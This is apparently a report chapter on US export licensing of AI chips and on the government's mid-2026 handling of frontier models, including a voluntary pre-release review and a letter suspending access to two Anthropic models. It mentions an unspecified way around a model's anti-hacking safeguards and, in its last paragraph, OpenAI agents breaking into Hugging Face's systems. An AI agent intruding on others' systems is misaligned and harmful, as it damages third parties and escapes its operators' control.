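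An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which describes controlled items in technical terms. Each entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology, and a chart shows which destinations require a licence for each reason. Most American products are not on the list and can go to most countries without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use requires one. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to foreign organisations on the Bureau's Entity List, or to export an ordinary product that they know will help build a chemical weapon. The rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan, but they fall under US control because the factories use American tools and software.

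Licence exceptions let an exporter skip the application if the sale meets published conditions, for example that the shipment is small or temporary. For some other sales, the Bureau presumes it will deny a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, which discourages companies from applying. When the Bureau lifted this presumption for certain chips in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

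Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or a refugee. A chip design company may therefore need a licence before an engineer from China can join a project.

The Bureau's fastest tool is the is-informed letter, which it uses to notify one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter takes effect immediately, and the Bureau does not have to publish it. In August 2022 the Bureau used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips to China, six weeks before it issued a general rule. It sent another to Anthropic in June 2026.

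### One application, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. Its license application names the product, quantity, value, buyer and intended use. Under the January 2026 rule, it must also certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for the same chip, and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers. The buyer must screen the people who use the servers remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm what the chips can do.

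The Bureau depends on the applicant for most of this information, and a false statement voids the licence. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* also requires officials to consider how reliable each party is and what American intelligence agencies know about it. Officials may therefore know more about the buyer than the seller does, whereas FDA reviewers rarely have such an independent source.

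The regulations set a time limit for every step:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Bureau checks the application and sends it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
| The other departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
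| A department that objects may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department that objects may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. If a department does not send a recommendation with reasons within 30 days, the Bureau assumes that department has no objection. The applicant can speak to the Operating Committee in person. An official at a level that requires Senate confirmation must sign a department's first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any later ones. These requirements probably keep departments from disputing minor sales.

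The clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the buyer, and during some consultations with foreign governments. If the Bureau plans to refuse, it must explain why, as far as secrecy allows, and say which changes might make the sale acceptable. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless the Bureau changes its mind, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant can then appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau.

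The regulations require the Bureau to resolve every application within 90 days or refer it to the President, but they set no consequence for missing that deadline. The exporter still cannot ship, so a delay works like a refusal, except that the company receives no reasons and has no decision to appeal. The appeals in the table don't help when the Bureau's own leaders are holding an application, because they begin only when departments disagree.

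### What the system lacks

Export licensing has an advantage over drug approval because departments with different aims take part in the same decision. The Commerce Department wants American companies to sell abroad, while the Defense Department has more reason to worry about what foreign armies might do with American products. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement, including the timetable for settling disputes.

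But nearly everyone who checks a licensing decision works for the executive branch. The FDA publishes much of its reasoning when it approves a drug, whereas the law keeps most information about export licences confidential. Industry committees advise on the technical limits in the control list, but no panel of outside experts debates a difficult application in public. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since an application may contain trade secrets and a refusal may reveal what American spies know, but outsiders can't tell whether the Bureau treats similar buyers alike.

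The U.S. Code also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The Bureau can change its rules without asking for comments first, and an exporter cannot ask a judge to decide whether the evidence supported a refusal. Companies can still argue that the Bureau violated the Constitution or a clear limit in the law. A Chinese textile company tried this after the Bureau added it to the Entity List over alleged forced labour, but an appeals court ruled against its request for an injunction in a 2022 opinion by Judge Katsas.

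Congress relies largely on reports, which do not always arrive on time. In a July 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was still asking for the Bureau's annual report for 2024. The 2025 report was due by the end of December 2025 but was finished in March 2026 or later, since it describes an indictment from that month. A law passed in August 2025 requires more annual reports, on inspections abroad and on licences involving listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

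Finally, Congress forbids the Bureau to charge for licences. The Bureau therefore does not depend on fees from the industry it regulates, as the FDA does, but exporters cannot pay for more reviewers and negotiate deadlines in return.

### Staff, delays and inspections

GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO still found that the Bureau needed long-term workforce planning, and recommended that it give the other departments all the information relevant to an application. The Bureau has since lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing* in Tom's Hardware.

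The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million (Torres 2026). Most of the increase would go to investigators. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the enforcement budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and the number of enforcement officers abroad from 25 to 65 (Kessler 2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* also mentions 38 new engineers to work on licences, who would testify in criminal cases as well.

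The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, which attributes the 2025 figure partly to a 43-day government shutdown. Meanwhile, the number of applications processed fell from 37,943 to about 30,500.

Exporters describe much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey of 31 exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the legal limit. Companies selling mainly to China had a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. The respondents were mostly large semiconductor companies, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The US-China Business Council's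 *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), an August survey of companies that trade with China, describes some cases as pending for one to two years.

The exporters and the Bureau could both be right, because the Bureau's average covers only the applications it has decided. If it decides 1,000 applications in 40 days each and leaves another 100 untouched for a year, the average is still 40 days. A regulator that publishes only this figure can improve it by neglecting its hardest cases. The age of the applications still waiting would be a better warning of delays.

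Part of the delay seems to come from Kessler himself. One current and two former employees told NPR that he personally screens every application for fear of making a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). If so, a company that appeals a refusal appeals to someone who has already seen its application. Kate Koren, who co-wrote the CSIS report and left the Bureau in January 2026, blames staff turnover and the administration's changing policy towards China. In her letter, Warren asks whether the committees that settle disputes still meet regularly.

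The Commerce Department says it no longer rubber-stamps applications that raise serious security questions (Reuters, *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say*, Malay Mail, 2025). It has clearly become stricter about companies on the Entity List. The Bureau says it granted them 16 licences in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under President Biden. But a stricter policy should produce refusals with reasons, and many exporters complain that they hear nothing back. Some told CSIS that they had hired lawyers with personal connections to officials just to find out where an application stood, which small companies can rarely afford.

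The Bureau also inspects buyers abroad to see whether they exist and whether they still have the goods. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before it decided on a licence, about one for every 565 applications it processed that calendar year. The rest came after shipment, when the Bureau can use a bad result to support a prosecution or stop the next sale but cannot easily get the goods back.

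### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. It measured them by total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number processed}.$$

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Adding up the TPP of every chip in an order gives a measure of computing power that works across chip models.

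The framework divided countries into three groups, soon called tiers. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could obtain chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption that licences would be denied. Most other countries each had a default limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the limit.

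Companies could exceed the limits by becoming approved data centre operators. Officials could then check a company's security once instead of reviewing each shipment. But a company based in the first tier had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power there and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, so it might design its whole international network around percentages that a later government could change.

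The framework also added the weights of some AI models to the control list for the first time. The new control covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, but exempted any model less powerful than the best one with published weights. Companies based in the first tier could still store the weights in most countries without a licence. The exemption partly solved the problem of an ageing threshold that *Certified Safe* describes, because it would have covered more models as published ones improved. It also meant that once someone published a dangerous model, the Bureau would stop controlling the weights of similar models, even dangerous ones. That makes sense for an export control, since a foreign buyer could download the published model, but it would be a strange rule for deciding what is safe to release.

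Nvidia and other companies objected that the limits would burden ordinary sales and push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. Allies disliked the ranking, which put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier. Supporters answered that without controls on third countries, Chinese companies could obtain the chips through intermediaries or use them remotely.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the framework, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and the promised replacement took 18 months.

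The framework had also moved an older licence requirement, covering overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, into another part of the regulations. When the Bureau stopped enforcing the framework, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The Bureau did not confirm in guidance that it did until May 31, 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. Dropping a new rule does not automatically restore the old one it rewrote, so designers should plan for repeal.

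### Changing rules on chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chip sales to China by a general rule in October 2022. The rule covered chips with both high processing performance and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as powerful as its best products but had slower connections. A year later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of only about 2,400 but has fast memory, which makes it useful for running trained models.

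In April 2025 an is-informed letter required a licence for the H20 too. The administration promised in July to grant licences, and Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In November the White House said it would not allow sales of a newer chip, the B30A, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). In December President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

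The January 2026 rule put that decision into effect. It replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the chips have to pass through the United States, where the government inspects them and collects a 25% import duty. The government may have chosen this route because the 2018 Act forbids licence fees and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

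Chinese companies could also rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes, and many of those chips served customers in China.

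A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this business. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies jointly to data centres that operate as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, but it would struggle to train a large model that way. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Framework, including the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls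 In The Cloud* (2026).

The Bureau says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rental arrangements, though many companies had understood them to be legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the Bureau's limit for deciding on an application is also 90 days. If reviews take as long as exporters report, many of these data centres will not get a licence in time.

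The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Bureau issued it. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with Beijing, according to *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ETV Bharat. Treasury did act as a check on Commerce here, though outside the formal procedure for disputes.

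### Smuggling, and whether the controls work

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. In one alleged scheme, smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers (finanzen.at, *Neue US-Hürden für KI-Chips*, 2026), so an inspector who checked only the labels would not have noticed that the real servers were missing.

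Smugglers either do not apply for a licence or lie about the buyer, so reviewing honest applications more carefully would stop few of them. This supports spending most of the new money on enforcement. Penalty totals depend too much on a few large cases to show whether smuggling has fallen. The Bureau's penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but one settlement with the software company Cadence made up $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties.

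The controls seem to make it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power. If chips were as easy to get as before, these companies would have little reason to rent them abroad or pay smugglers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for the company than money. Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. The model's success is therefore weak evidence against the controls now in force, but it shows that a badly chosen limit can let through chips capable of training a strong model.

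Without controls, American companies would have had little reason to turn away Chinese customers. In the earlier inequality, $c_0 \cdot h$ is therefore close to zero, and even a licensing system with gaps stops more sales than the default would. It is less certain that this slows China's progress in AI over the long run, because the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Some American officials hoped that allowing H200 sales would slow China's push for chip independence, but Beijing had already told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. China was trying to build its own semiconductor industry well before 2022, so the American controls explain only part of that policy, and reversing them would probably not end it.

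## How the US government handled frontier models in mid-2026

In June 2026 the US government tried two ways of controlling frontier models within ten days. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, which responded by switching off two models that customers were already using. Congress had passed no law on reviewing frontier models, so the two measures are good evidence of how the US government acts by default when under pressure.

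### From Mythos to a draft order

The Trump administration came into office opposed to AI regulation, but many officials became more worried in April, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview and warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws to distribute widely. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Much of the later argument was about who should have early access, because such a model could help defenders repair their systems or help attackers break into them, depending on who got it first.

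In March the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of the company's models (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic sued. The dispute made it harder for outsiders to tell whether later government decisions about the company's models reflected security concerns or a grudge.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, already had some access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give its parent agency access to major new models before and after release. On May 5 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it deleted the details from its website within days, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). By then it had reportedly carried out 40 evaluations of unreleased models.

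At about the same time, Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, compared the planned review to FDA drug approval. An early draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory. But the White House chief of staff reportedly played down Hassett's remarks, and the draft that leaked in May made the review voluntary. The government would get access to certain models for 90 days before launch, and a clause ruled out mandatory licensing. The draft therefore lacked the main features of drug approval, because it did not require developers to submit anything or let officials refuse approval.

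The draft also assigned the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. The NSA would evaluate the models in secret, and CAISI's parent agency and other bodies would help decide which models to test. Görgen objects that the FDA publishes its evaluations and can be challenged in court, whereas intelligence agencies answer mainly to congressional committees that meet in private.

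Trump planned to sign the order on May 21 and invited executives from the leading developers. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand, saying the order could have been a "blocker" in the competition with China. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had each spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks had told an official that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. Drug companies can also lobby the FDA's leaders, but a few phone calls cannot remove their legal duty to seek approval.

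### The order of June 2

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the government's period of access from 90 days to 30. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities and a classified threshold.

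If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can choose these partners together. The order sets no procedure for officials to follow if they find something dangerous. They can warn the developer, but the order doesn't give them the power to stop the release.

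Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that Sacks welcomed the change to 30 days because developers could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a launch. He also wrote that the review should apply only to large jumps in hacking ability, not to every new version of a model. That would spare most of the fine-tuned models that pose a problem for *Certified Safe*. But the order contains no such rule, and someone would still have to test a new version to find out whether its hacking ability had jumped.

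In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, advised the White House to select developers for review instead of individual models. It reasoned that a system's abilities come from the combination of a model, its scaffolding and the computing power it uses. This approach would avoid arguments about whether a change creates a new model, but officials would still have to decide what to examine at each company and when.

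The final text kept the draft's clause against licensing, under which nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The clause does not rule out requiring permission, because another clause preserves departments' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### An unpublished framework

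The order gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details of the voluntary review. They met the deadline, but the White House did not publish the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then presented the final version to selected companies and did not let them scan or photograph it.

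Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Several parts of the administration would be involved, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

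Reviewing a nearly finished model is useful because the results apply to what the public will get. But it repeats the problem Justice Douglas saw in nuclear licensing. By that stage the developer has paid for training and probably set a launch date, so it has strong reasons to explain away a bad result.

Exempting models with published weights is also odd. A developer can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. If only some models can be reviewed before release, open ones arguably need it more. The exemption may reflect the administration's support for open models, or a worry that a voluntary review would look like the start of a ban.

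More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump in September to publish the framework. The signatories, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, accepted that parts of it might need to stay secret, but not its standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing it only with the largest companies would help entrench them. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings.

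Secrecy about the NSA's tests is easier to justify than secrecy about the procedure for companies. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Neither concern justifies keeping companies from knowing whom to contact, how long each step takes or how to dispute a decision. Semafor reported that companies outside the briefings might decline to take part simply because they knew too little. The White House had still not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

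### The letter of June 12

While agencies were still writing the framework, the Commerce Department acted on its own. Earlier in June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class model with safeguards against its use for hacking. An Amazon researcher found what appeared to be a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, Reddie reports.

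The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national could access Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. Under the export rule on sharing technology inside the United States, the order also covered foreigners living there and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Reddie suggests the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the harm from the order obvious to Americans.

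In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that a demonstration the company had reviewed exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, but a group of cybersecurity experts also urged the government to reverse the decision, and one researcher who had seen the work disputed that it was a way around the safeguards, according to Hoefer.

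### Two legal grounds

The Commerce Department relied on two powers, both written with other technologies in mind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

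The legal analysis on Mondaq identifies several difficulties. The earlier AI Diffusion Framework had controlled model weights, but Anthropic kept its weights on servers and let customers send questions over the internet. The department had previously advised that such remote use, like that of rented chips, did not count as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

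The regulations also define controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not say what that item was. The second ground had a plausible factual basis, because a foreign spy agency would want a model that finds security flaws. But this did not clearly justify a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. A narrower order might have been easy to evade through an intermediary, as chip smugglers have shown, but the department did not make that argument publicly.

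Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's requirements for interagency consultation and public notice before identifying an emerging technology. They also asked who had tested the models, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic was given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume. A clear approval procedure would have settled most of these questions in advance.

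A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Officials relaxed the order before a court could settle that question. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The restriction on Fable 5 remained, even though Fable had more safeguards. That makes some sense for an export control, which depends on who the users are, because the government had a list of Mythos users but no such list for Fable, which was open to the public.

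The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By then Fable 5 had been off the market for more than half the length of the executive order's review period.

The letter also affected OpenAI, which had not received it. On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its next models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked on a repeatable process. OpenAI was not legally required to comply, but it had just watched the government block a competitor's best models, so it had good reason to agree.

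### Both measures and the five questions

The table compares the review created by the executive order with the letter to Anthropic.

| Question | Voluntary review | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits what? | A developer may offer an unreleased closed model | No submission; the department chose two models already in use |
| Who judges, and on what information? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; officials from several agencies can examine them | The Commerce Secretary, after a warning from Amazon; the department did not publish its evidence |
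| How do the parties settle disagreement? | No published procedure; the developer can decline to take part | Private talks or a licence application |
| What follows a refusal or a missed deadline? | Officials cannot refuse; the developer may release the model | Access stays blocked, with no deadline for withdrawing the letter |
| Who checks the judges? | Congress, though it may not know the rules | Congress, and courts to a limited extent |

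The voluntary review gives officials early access to a model but no power to block it. The letter gave the Commerce Department that power, but only after Fable 5 had gone on sale. Drug regulators have both early access and the power to refuse approval, so a developer knows before launch whether it may proceed. A frontier model developer could complete the voluntary review, release its model and still receive a letter the following week.

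Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups before the launch. The government did not stop the launch, but acted within days of hearing from Amazon. Hoefer points out that no published standard connects the results of CAISI's tests to any restriction. New evidence can justify reversing a decision, but nobody outside the government could tell what would have counted as passing the tests.

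Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials shape the industry case by case without clear rules. A new design has to beat this default, which includes voluntary testing, secret thresholds, requests that companies find hard to refuse, and an old law that the government can apply overnight.

### Was the draft order worse than nothing?

Critics raised two different fears as the plan developed. Görgen thought the May draft would give secret testing by spies the reputation of a drug approval system. He argues that a model the NSA has examined has not necessarily passed a safety review, and that the NSA's job is to protect the United States, not users in other countries. The agency might also want to exploit a newly discovered flaw rather than help fix it. Others feared hidden regulation. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute,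 a libertarian think tank, worried that officials could use its provision on trusted partners against companies they disliked. In August, after officials had briefed selected companies on the framework, Thierer told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

Supporters saw the final order as a modest improvement. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised its voluntary, gradual approach for prioritizing the protection of critical infrastructure. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to advanced models.

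The invented example from earlier gives a rough idea of how much a review without a veto could achieve. The default stopped 2 of the 5 dangerous models, and a mandatory gate with the 80% test stopped 4. Suppose the government runs the same test on every model but can only advise, and developers follow two thirds of its warnings, as they did with their own warnings. The review then stops about 2.7 dangerous models, only a third of the gate's improvement over the default. But it refuses no harmless models, and if Sacks is right about the timing, it delays hardly any.

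The actual review would achieve less than this, because it covers only hacking and leaves out open models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers might decline to participate, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be long enough. It also notes that the order provided no new money for the testing. One of the review's main benefits is early warning, which it can provide even without stopping a model. If officials learn that a model can break into a widely used program, they can help repair the program before the model's release. The order also created a clearinghouse where government and industry would share newly discovered flaws and coordinate repairs.

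The draft was probably better than nothing as a way to warn defenders, and the 90-day version would have given them more time to act. It would have been worse than nothing if developers had cut their own testing because the NSA was checking, or if customers had treated secret government access as proof of safety, a mistake that Hassett's comparison with the FDA made more likely. Withdrawing the draft did not avoid the problems of secrecy, since intelligence agencies and companies could keep making private arrangements without an order.

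### Acting fast without giving reasons

The best argument for the June letter is that a normal rule would have taken months. If hackers could get past Fable 5's safeguards, waiting for public comments would have been reckless. Suppose switching the model off costs its users $20 million a day, while leaving it on allows $1 billion of extra damage a day if the warning is correct. Switching it off is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2% chance of being correct. An unconfirmed report from a serious researcher could easily meet that standard.

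Hoefer describes two ways of deciding when to restrict a model. Under the first, officials ask whether the model gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic relied on this test in its defence, and if the company was right about other models, switching off Fable 5 prevented little harm. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss this view too quickly, because a government that waits for proof may act only after the ability has spread.

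That argument is strongest for published weights. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw access at any time, although attackers will still know about any flaws they have already found. Competitors could also use the model's answers to train a copy. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might do this. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

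Officials may have had good reason to act on Friday night, but that would not justify saying nothing for the next two weeks. Within a few days they could have tried the technique on other models and told Anthropic the results in confidence. Publishing the technique might have helped attackers, but sharing it with the company that had to fix it would not have. When the FDA needs to stop a trial quickly, it can order a clinical hold by phone, but it must then send the sponsor a written explanation within 30 days.

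An emergency power over AI models could work the same way, with a shorter deadline because models become outdated faster than drugs. The order would take effect immediately and expire after perhaps a week unless officials gave the company written reasons and explained what would get the restriction lifted. Mondaq suggests that the Commerce Department could also turn a letter into a published control once it knows which technical features concern it. Other developers could then check their own models against the control before releasing them.

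### Proposals to strengthen the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the order's voluntary approach and focuses on who assesses the models. The NSA's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government officials would still make the final decision.

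The research centres have secure buildings and experience with classified work. Their contracts restrict outside business, so unlike auditors hired by developers, they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on government contracts, and some already work for the agencies whose decisions they would check. They might therefore be better at finding technical errors than at telling the NSA that its threshold is wrong. An extra assessor also takes up time in a review that lasts at most 30 days.

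The second proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to consult the security agencies and publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200 on the day Trump signed the order. Early access is valuable, but the order contained no criteria for choosing which organisations get it. With published criteria, a rural hospital or a small water company could find out whether it qualifies, and if officials left out a company they disliked, it would have grounds to complain.

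These changes would improve the second and fifth answers in the table, but officials would still have no power to refuse a release. If the Commerce Department thought a developer had ignored a serious warning, it would probably send another letter.

### Less public testing and more self-policing

CAISI might have been the natural place for a more open review, but it weakened during 2026. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one left after a few months. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the centre as having no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The FDA charges more than CAISI's annual budget for three drug applications. The centre also stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

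In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The arrangement might bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also make an inconvenient test result easier to suppress, especially if the centre no longer publishes its work.

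Over the summer, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This exposed another gap in the White House framework, which had no process for publicly reporting incidents before a model's release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). In October the NSA, the renamed centre and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for preventing, handling and reporting such incidents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

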